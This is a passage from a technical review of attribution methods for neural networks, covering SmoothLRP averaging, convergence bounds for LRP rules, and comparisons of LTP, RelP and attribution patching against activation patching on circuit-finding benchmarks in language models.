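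Raulf and colleagues applied the same idea to LRP. SmoothLRP estimates the expected credit

E[Rᵢ(x + ε)], where ε is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Rᵢ is the credit that reaches input i after a complete LRP pass. Noise is added only to the input, but it changes every activation and denominator inside the network. The method then averages the final scores, not the denominators. Raulf and colleagues used 50 noisy copies with σ = 0.05 and applied an ordinary LRP rule to each.

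They compared smoothed and unsmoothed heatmaps of a picture of a castle, using the VGG16 classifier and several LRP rules, and found what they called minor improvements. The smoothed heatmaps had less noise below the castle, and the positive credit around the building covered more connected areas. On 300 ImageNet images, with a mixture of rules for different layers, smoothing almost always reduced background noise. Six people then chose the heatmaps they thought explained the label better. They tended to prefer the unsmoothed version when it showed more edges and detail, which smoothing often removes.

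The variation between the noisy copies can also help detect images altered to fool a classifier. Raulf and colleagues slightly altered 300 images, and the classifier misidentified 253 of them. On average, scores varied more across noisy copies of altered images than of normal ones, and a threshold on this variation caught 138 of the 253. Painting the 1,000 pixels whose scores varied most white, and repeating this until the label changed, restored the correct label for 44 of the 138.

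The researchers describe these results as preliminary. The heatmap comparisons rely on visual judgement, so they don't show whether smoothing makes the scores better at predicting the effect of removing pixels.

### Why some averages never settle

Averaging reduces noise only if the scores have a finite mean. Shares with a denominator that can cross zero may not. Suppose noise makes a sum z vary, and its probability density p is continuous and positive at zero. Close to zero, p(z) is then at least some constant c > 0. For any small δ, and any η smaller than δ, the values of z between η and δ in size contribute at least

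2c · ln(δ/η)

to the mean of 1/|z|. As η approaches zero, this grows without limit, so the mean of 1/|z| is infinite.

In the running example, suppose the +10 stays fixed while noise moves the −9.9, so that z is normal with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. The credit arriving at the sum is always 1. The first input's share is 10/z, which is 100 without noise. Averages of many such shares approximately follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. Averaging over more noisy copies does not make the distribution narrower, because occasionally a copy's z is so close to zero that its share outweighs all the others. Half of all averages fall outside the range from about −4 to +149, whether they use a thousand copies or a million.

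The median share is about 71 in this example, and it converges as the number of copies grows. But medians of more than two shares need not add up to 1, so using them can break conservation.

This problem arises only where the arriving credit is not proportional to z, as at attention scores that receive credit through the identity rule. In a ReLU network, by contrast, the credit is proportional to z if the basic rule includes the biases in its denominators, and SmoothLRP with that rule is then an average of gradient times input.

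A floor makes the mean finite, but a very low floor doesn't help much in practice. With ε = 0.000001, the share can still reach 10 million. Its standard deviation is about 22,000, so reducing the standard error of the average to 1 would take almost 500 million copies. SafeDenom with β = 0.8 keeps the share at about +0.63 or −0.63, depending on the sign of z. The average converges to 0.43, and 50 copies bring the standard error down to about 0.06. In this case, averaging also removes SafeDenom's jump at zero, so the average share changes sign gradually as the mean of z passes through zero.

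### Bounds on the number of copies

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, worked out how quickly averages settle under several LRP rules. They had in mind SmoothLRP and medical imaging, where researchers often average a model's results over recoloured versions of the same image. Their main tool is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities. If every score lies in an interval of width w, the probability that an average over m independent copies misses the true mean by d or more is at most

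2 · exp(−2md²/w²)

The error shrinks as 1/√m for any rule with a finite w, and the rules differ in how large w can become. Binder and colleagues assume that the outputs start with non-negative credits adding up to 1, that credit passes unchanged through activation functions, and that the inputs' shares at each unit add up to 1. They derived these limits for a network with n layers:

| Rule | Limit on w | Ten layers |
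|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | 1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, with β > 0 | 2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹ | 786,432 for β = 1 |
| Gamma, with γ ≥ 4 | 2ⁿ⁻¹ · bⁿ⁻¹ · (b + 1/(√γ − 1)), where b = (1 + γ)/(1 + γ − √γ) | about 1,600 for γ = 100 |
| Plain gradient | 2 · Lⁿ⁻¹ · (product of the weight norms) | depends on the weights |

L is the steepest slope of the activation function. The limits for the positive-only and alpha-beta rules do not depend on the weights. The gamma rule's limit holds only if, at every unit with any positive contributions, the negative contributions total less than √γ times the positive ones. With γ = 100 the factor is 10, which keeps the negative total well away from the value at which the rule's denominator reaches zero.

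These limits describe the worst case and are too loose to choose m in practice. To keep the error of a score below 0.1 with 95% probability, the inequality requires 185 copies with the positive-only rule, but about 10¹⁴ with the alpha-beta rule in a ten-layer network. A simpler argument gives a better limit, because the absolute shares of the alpha-beta rule with β = 1 add up to at most 3 at each unit, so w is at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The theorems also cover only layers that compute weighted sums, not the products in attention and gated MLPs.

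Binder and colleagues used two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-V2-S, and a small image transformer, Swin-V2-Tiny. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they computed two averages from separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies and measured the distance between them, which should be small if the averages have settled. Because methods produce scores on very different scales, they repeated the comparison after rescaling every average to the same length.

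Binder and colleagues presented a later version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026. The following figures come from that version's supplement and are for 50 copies with Gaussian noise. Each is the median distance for gradient times input divided by the median distance for the LRP rule, so numbers above 1 favour LRP.

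| Rule | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, rescaled | EfficientNet | EfficientNet, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | 528 | 6.9 | 1,482 | 7.8 |
| Alpha-beta (2 and 1) | 84 | 3.0 | 454 | 3.0 |
| Gamma (1,000) | 488 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Gamma (100) | 364 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

LRP's large advantage in the unscaled columns comes mostly from its scores being smaller numbers. After rescaling, the positive-only and alpha-beta rules still settle faster than gradient times input, by a factor of 3 to 8. Their rescaled advantage over the plain gradient is smaller, and with Gaussian noise the alpha-beta rule does worse than the plain gradient on all three networks.

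The gamma rule's results on EfficientNet changed greatly between versions. With γ = 100, its unscaled ratio was 904 in the 2025 preprint and 0.1 in the later version. According to the preprint, nobody checked whether the condition on γ held, and the later figures suggest that it often didn't. With γ = 1,000, the unscaled ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as the number of copies rises from 25 to 100. For the positive-only rule, whose scores are bounded, it stays near 1,480. The distance for gradient times input must therefore shrink at the normal rate, by about half, while the gamma rule's distance hardly shrinks at all. An average of shares with denominators near zero would behave this way. A variant that tunes γ automatically brought the ratio for γ = 1,000 back up to 1,077 with 50 copies, which also points to small denominators as the cause.

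Fast convergence does not make a rule more faithful. A heatmap that never changed would converge after one copy. The positive-only rule, which converges fastest in the table, comes close to this in deep networks, where Sixt and colleagues found nearly the same map for every class. Binder and colleagues regard independence from the weights as a form of robustness, which they say explains why randomising a network's upper layers changes LRP maps little. Sixt and colleagues count the same insensitivity as a failure. Both descriptions fit the mathematics, but a researcher who wants to know what a particular set of weights does has reason to side with Sixt and colleagues.

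### What the baseline and the neighbourhood decide

An average answers a question about all the inputs it covers, and the user chooses those inputs. For a product of two linear branches with values g = 2 and u = 3, integrated gradients gives these credits from different baselines:

| Baseline g and u | Credit to g | Credit to u | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 and 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
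| 0 and 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The second row gives the same result as freezing the gate, because a gate that has the same value in the baseline can't explain any of the difference in output. In the French-text example, the head that opened the gate would get credit if the baseline were an English prompt but might not if it were another French prompt, and both results are correct for their baselines.

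A zero baseline causes a further problem in transformers. If the path scales an MLP's input towards zero, the normalisation before the MLP cancels the scaling until the input is tiny. If the input has a root mean square of 1 and the normalisation adds 10⁻⁶ under the square root, the normalised input reaches 90% of its final size within the first 0.2% of the path from zero. Even 300 evenly spaced steps would miss most of the change, because the first step is already past that point. Using a second prompt as the baseline, as in EAP-IG, usually avoids this. But the blended embeddings between two prompts don't correspond to any text, so the averaged slopes partly describe the model's behaviour on inputs it would never receive.

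Averaging does not remove real cancellation either. In the earlier example with y = 3z, integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives +30 and −29.7, just as gradient times input does. If both contributions came from the same token, its score would still be 0.3, and averaging over noise with mean zero would not change the score.

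## Testing attributions against interventions

Attribution scores can be stable and still wrong. Ranking the tokens of a prompt by their position would give the same order under any amount of noise, but it would not show which tokens the model used. To check the scores, researchers remove or replace parts of the input or the model and compare the resulting change in the output with the scores.

### Removing tokens and keeping them

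A removal test deletes the highest-ranked tokens first and records how fast the probability of the right answer falls. A retention test keeps only the highest-ranked tokens and records how much of that probability remains. Researchers often run both because each can miss tokens that matter. If a paragraph gives the answer twice, removing either mention changes little, although either one alone would be enough. If the answer depends on combining two facts, the model loses the answer when either fact is removed, but keeping only one of them doesn't recover it.

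Jantsch and colleagues ran both tests on their method, LTP, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks were completing factual statements, answering questions about a paragraph, and classifying film reviews. To remove a token, they replaced its embedding with zeros. For the questions and reviews, they did this only inside the paragraph or review, leaving the surrounding instructions intact. The table gives the area under the retention curve minus the area under the removal curve, on a scale where the original probability is 100.

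| Ranking | Facts | Questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention from the last token | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Information flow routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

LTP did best on all three tasks, and its relative lead was largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread across many words. Keeping words in LTP's order preserved nearly all of the probability (99.5 on average), but removing them in the same order left 69.3.

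The fifth row is a real example of a stable but unfaithful ranking. The importances in Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes lie between 0 and 1, so cancellation can't inflate them, but on two of the three tasks they ranked tokens worse than chance. One likely reason is that the routes are the same for every possible answer.

Plain attention weights do almost as well as LTP on the questions. When the answer appears in one place in a paragraph, the last token probably attends to it, so this task is a weak test of any rule for gates or cancellation. LTP beats gradient times input by much more, but the two methods treat normalisation, activation functions and products differently, so the table can't show which of these changes helped.

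### Removing heads and neurons

Jantsch and colleagues also ranked the attention heads and MLP neurons of the same model. The first three numeric columns are for factual statements, and the last is for the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

| Ranking | Removal (lower is better) | Retention | Difference | Difference on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 19.8 | 27.6 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
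| Information flow routes | 0.3 | 34.7 | 34.4 | 29.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Heads by size of activation | 0.7 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| LTP | 0.0 | 123.5 | 123.5 | 86.9 |

The removal test hardly separates the methods. Any order that starts with a few essential components wrecks the output at once, so every method except the random order scores below 1. The retention test is more informative, and LTP's advantage there depends on the task. On IOI, ranking heads by the size of their activations did better than LTP, even though that ranking doesn't depend on which answer is being explained.

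LTP's retention curve looks better than its area suggests. With about 0.001% of the components in place, the probability of the right name rose above 140% of its original value, then fell as components that oppose the name returned. Jantsch and colleagues blame approximation errors and the fact that LTP explains a logit instead of a probability.

An example shows why the second point matters. Suppose "Alice" has a logit of 5, "Bob" has a logit of 4, and no other token matters. The probability of "Alice" is then 73%. If one head lowers the "Bob" logit by 2 and leaves the "Alice" logit unchanged, removing that head raises the "Bob" logit to 6 and cuts the probability of "Alice" to 27%. Attributing the "Alice" logit gives this head a score of 0, while attributing the difference between the two logits gives it +2.

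### Why near-zero effects scramble a ranking

Replacing activations with zeros can put a model into states it never reaches in normal use. To check that this had not misled them, Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP's scores with the results of exact activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 200 IOI prompts.

| Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, all heads | 0.80 |
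| Heads shared between the two top-20 lists | 70% |
| Rank correlation, heads with a real effect | 0.905 |
| Same sign, heads with a real effect | 100% |
| Rank correlation, all heads | 0.39 |

The last figure does not contradict the others, because about 900 of the heads had a negligible effect and a rank correlation counts a swap of two neighbours among these weak heads as much as one at the top. If three heads have true effects of 0.003, 0.001 and −0.002, an error of 0.004 in any one score can change their order. The same error would not change the rank of a head whose effect is 2.

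An idealised calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose LTP and patching agreed perfectly on the order of the 124 heads with a real effect and on which 900 heads were negligible, but ordered those 900 at random. The expected rank correlation would be about

1 − (900/1,024)³ = 0.32

So a rank correlation near 0.39 is compatible with almost complete agreement about every head that matters. The problem is using a single rank correlation for all heads, and it would affect any attribution method in a model where most components are idle.

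The Pearson correlation of 0.80 depends mostly on the largest effects, and it means that a straight line through the scores accounts for 64% of the variation in the patching effects. The 70% overlap may be the most relevant figure for someone looking for a circuit, because it means that six of LTP's top 20 heads are not in the top 20 by patching. The comparison also covers only heads and one templated task, so it does not test the credit assigned to SwiGLU neurons.

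Speed is the reason to accept such errors. On the question-answering data, LTP needed 129 seconds and activation patching 5,371.

### RelP and attribution patching

Attribution patching, like its edge version EAP, multiplies the change in an activation by a slope. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps this change but computes the slope with LRP rules. Like LibraGrad, it freezes the attention weights, the normalisation and the smooth factor inside each activation function, and halves the gradient at the product in a gated MLP. It therefore takes as little compute as attribution patching, and it never divides credit by a sum of contributions, so it needs no floor on the denominator.

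The RelP paper compared relevance patching (RelP) and attribution patching against activation patching on 100 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts in eight models: three sizes of GPT-2, two of Pythia, two of Qwen2, and Gemma 2 2B. RelP's scores correlated better with the effects measured by activation patching, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

This is direct evidence that the LRP rules as a set improve on the plain gradient, but weaker evidence about any single rule. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gate branch, so the half split does not apply there, and any improvement must come from freezing the normalisation, the activation functions or the attention weights. In Qwen2 and Gemma 2, all four changes act together.

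### Circuits made of single neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied RelP to individual SwiGLU neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested it on subject-verb agreement, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", for example, and "is" to "are" after "The parent". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of such prompts to rank the neurons and 40 other pairs to evaluate the ranking.

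The evaluation replaced neurons' activations with their averages over a dataset, which disturbs the model less than setting them to zero. One test replaced every neuron outside the circuit, and the other replaced only the neurons in it. If the circuit is perfect, the model keeps its full preference for the right verb in the first test and loses all of it in the second.

With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to this ideal on both tests, counting a neuron separately at each token position. The model has roughly 450,000 neurons per position. RelP beat integrated gradients in almost every setting and used one backward pass instead of ten.

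The choice of units affected circuit size more than the choice of attribution method. Researchers had often used the coordinates of an MLP's output vector as units. Using the neurons' activations before the output matrix instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, even with integrated gradients. A good attribution method applied to the output coordinates would still have produced a large, diffuse circuit.

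The result supports the half split and frozen gates in a modern gated model, but it does not isolate their effect, because switching from integrated gradients to RelP changes the backward rules and also removes the averaging. The task may also be easy for attribution methods, since even plain gradient times input does well on subject-verb agreement in a later study.

### A benchmark that changes one rule at a time

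The later study, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), introduces a method that learns a ranking of components by gradient descent instead of computing it from one backward pass. At each training step, the method picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the others' activations with those from a second prompt, and adjusts the ranking scores to preserve the original answer. To evaluate it, Arora et al. reran many attribution methods on a public benchmark of circuit-finding tasks.

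The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components and gives all others their activations from a prompt with a different answer. It measures the fraction of the original logit difference that remains at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the components. The score is the area under the curve of this fraction against circuit size. A ranking that restored the full difference with the first few components would score about 1. As in the retention tests, leaving out components that oppose the answer can push the score higher.

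A ranking that restores nothing until more than half of the components are included scores 0.25, because the two largest circuits contain 50% and 100% of the components and the area under a straight line from 0 to 1 between them is 0.25. The results below treat each attention head and each MLP block as one component, and integrated gradients averages over ten points.

| Task and model | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | AttnLRP |
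|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| Indirect object, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 1.52 | 1.88 |
| Addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Subtraction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma 2 2B | 1.22 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
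| Average of all 12 pairs | 0.46 | 1.30 | 1.32 |

Gradient times input fails badly on several tasks where integrated gradients and AttnLRP succeed. It also fails on four more arithmetic tasks in Llama, involving plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. For these tasks, the study scored each component separately at every token position. Gradient times input got 0.14 on all four, slightly below a random order (0.17 to 0.18), while integrated gradients got 0.91 to 1.20 and AttnLRP got 0.72 to 1.19. On subject-verb agreement, the three methods got similar results.

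The failure on arithmetic mostly disappears when the components are single neurons. Gradient times input scores 1.00 to 1.60, about the same as integrated gradients (0.99 to 1.41). But this score gives most of its weight to large circuits. Arora, Acharya and colleagues therefore also report a measure that gives small circuits more weight, based on how often the circuit still prefers the right answer. On that measure, gradient times input still scores well below integrated gradients, at 0.27 to 0.38 against 0.49 to 0.55.

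They trace the difference between weak and strong methods on the main benchmark to how the methods rank MLP blocks, since their rankings of attention heads differ little. This narrows down where the problem is but does not explain it. Unlike the share rule, gradient times input does not divide by small sums, so the amplification described earlier cannot be the direct cause.

The benchmark is more useful than most tests for judging stabilisers, because several of the methods differ in only one respect. The next table gives the average score over the 12 task-and-model pairs before and after each change.

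| Change | Before | After | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the slope over ten points instead of using one | 0.46 | 1.30 | 12 |
| Use the softmax's ordinary slope instead of a rule that divides by the attention score | 0.56 | 1.32 | 12 |
| Halve the gradient at both products in attention | 0.85 | 1.32 | 9 |
| Freeze the attention weights | 0.85 | 0.72 | 8 |

Averaging has the clearest support, but the number of points matters. Five points gave an average score of only 0.82, while thirty gave 1.29, no better than ten. Hanna and colleagues had found five points sufficient in GPT-2 small, and that model did fairly well with five here too (1.29 on IOI). But a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 0.25 on IOI with five points and 1.37 with ten. Another version takes one random point between the two prompts in each pair and averages over the pairs. It needs only as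 many backward passes as gradient times input, and it scored 1.31 on average.

Of the results in these studies, the second row comes closest to testing the small-denominator problem directly. The worse-performing rule conserves credit at the softmax by dividing by the attention score, whose zero point is arbitrary. In the earlier example of three tokens with scores of 0.1, −1.9 and −2.9, it would replace the first score's slope of 0.203 with 14.9. The rule also does not account for which token's value helped the output, so the division may not cause the whole gap.

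The third row concerns the doubling of credit at products. On addition in Llama, halving the gradient at both products raised the score from 0.28 to 1.21. Here the doubling increases the credit of paths through attention relative to paths around it, which changes the ranking.

The last row compares RelP, which freezes the attention weights, with a version that lets the ordinary gradient through them. Freezing helped on eight pairs, mostly by a little, and hurt on three, two of them by about 0.9 or more.

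RelP's average of 0.72 conflicts with the neuron-level study, in which Arora, Wu and colleagues report that RelP was the best attribution method on the same benchmark. The two studies share a first author, and differences in settings or choice of components could explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, RelP's strong result on subject-verb agreement is weak evidence that it will outperform other methods elsewhere.

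None of these variants sets a minimum value for a denominator or treats positive and negative contributions separately. Chen and colleagues' sweep does isolate the effect of such a minimum, but it involved no interventions.

### Effects that cancel inside a gradient

Attribution patching can also miss an important component when its direct and indirect effects on the output nearly cancel. The direct effect passes through the residual stream, and the indirect effect passes through later layers that react to the component. If the two effects have opposite signs, the slope combines them into a small total, and a modest error in either effect can exceed that total. Kramár and colleagues described this problem in 2024 when they introduced AtP*, an improved form of attribution patching.

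In an invented example, a component in the first of five layers directly raises the answer's logit by 3.0. The gradient-based estimate is that layer 3 will respond by lowering the logit by 2.9, so attribution patching gives the component a score of 0.1. But this estimate is reliable only for small changes. Replacing the activation switches off layer 3's neurons partway through the change, so they lower the logit by only 1.5. The component's true effect is therefore 1.5, fifteen times its score, and a search that keeps only high-scoring components will miss it.

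The remedy, GradDrop, runs one backward pass for each layer and blocks the gradient through that layer's attention and MLP while leaving the residual stream open. It then averages the absolute values of the results. In the example, blocking layer 2, 4 or 5 changes nothing and gives 0.1 each time, but blocking layer 3 removes the opposing effect and gives 3.0. The average over these four layers is

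(0.1 + 3.0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.825

The component now scores eight times as high and is more likely to be shortlisted for exact patching. The boost is smaller in deeper models, however. If a 32-layer model had the same two effects, the average over the other 31 layers would be 0.19.

GradDrop also can't distinguish an error in the slope from a real cancellation. If layer 3 really lowered the logit by 2.9, the true effect would be 0.1 and the score of 0.825 would be far too high. Such an overestimate is acceptable for a shortlist, where a false alarm requires one extra forward pass, but it makes the score a poor estimate of the effect of removal. Taking absolute values also discards the sign.

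Kramár and colleagues concluded that attribution patching outperformed the other fast approximations they tried and that AtP* improved on it further. In the benchmark results of Arora, Acharya and colleagues, however, AtP* did better than attribution patching on only two of the eight task-and-model pairs with scores for both, worse on one and the same on five. No difference was larger than 0.03, and AtP* needed up to 32 times as many backward passes. AtP* also recomputes the softmax exactly when it replaces a query or key, so even this comparison changes two things at once. The score is an area computed over ten circuit sizes, which may also be too coarse to show whether AtP* recovered one or two components that attribution patching missed.

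A sign error may explain the arithmetic failures. The study notes that attribution patching and gradient times input are the same calculation, yet its table lists them separately, with scores of 0.95 and 0.26 on addition. The difference is probably in how the rankings treat sign. Attribution patching scores below 1 on every task, as it would if its ranking used absolute values and so included components that strongly oppose the answer as well as those that support it. If so, the gradient found the right components for addition but gave at least one essential component the wrong sign, which put it at the bottom of the signed ranking. This is an inference from the table, not a finding of the study, but anyone with the scores could check it quickly.

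### Heads that oppose the answer

In IOI, some of the cancellation is part of how the model works. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small includes name movers, which copy the right name to the output, and negative name movers, which lower that name's logit. If the name movers add 5 to the logit and the negative name movers subtract 3, the amplification factor is 4, and both contributions are real. Removing the negative name movers would raise the logit by 3.

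Jantsch and colleagues say that LTP misses some mechanisms, including the negative name movers, because it explains a logit. Their point is clearest for heads that act on a competing name, as in the example with "Alice" and "Bob". But any signed method should give a negative score to a head that lowers the correct name's logit.

The retention tests show how strongly components can oppose one another. LTP could score 123.5 on factual statements only because a partial model often gave the right answer a higher probability than the whole model did. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, the learned ranking of connections between components scored 10.59 on IOI in GPT-2 small, which means that its circuits produced more than ten times the original logit difference, averaged over circuit sizes. Part of that may be an artefact of running the model in combinations of states that never normally occur, since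 the method trains on this kind of intervention. Still, the result suggests that the original difference is the small amount left after much larger effects cancel.

Opposition and redundancy also limit how well activation patching can serve as ground truth. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that start copying the name when the usual name movers are disabled. Patching one name mover therefore understates its role, because the backups partly compensate for the loss. Arora, Acharya and colleagues tested a ranking based on exact patching of one component at a time. Its scores average about 1.15 over the 12 pairs, lower than those of integrated gradients or AttnLRP. On IOI in Llama 3.1 8B it scored only 0.42, against 1.88 for AttnLRP. An attribution method that matched single patches perfectly would have scored just as low. A high correlation with activation patching is therefore good evidence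 that a method captures the effect of changing one component, but much weaker evidence that it identifies which components work together.
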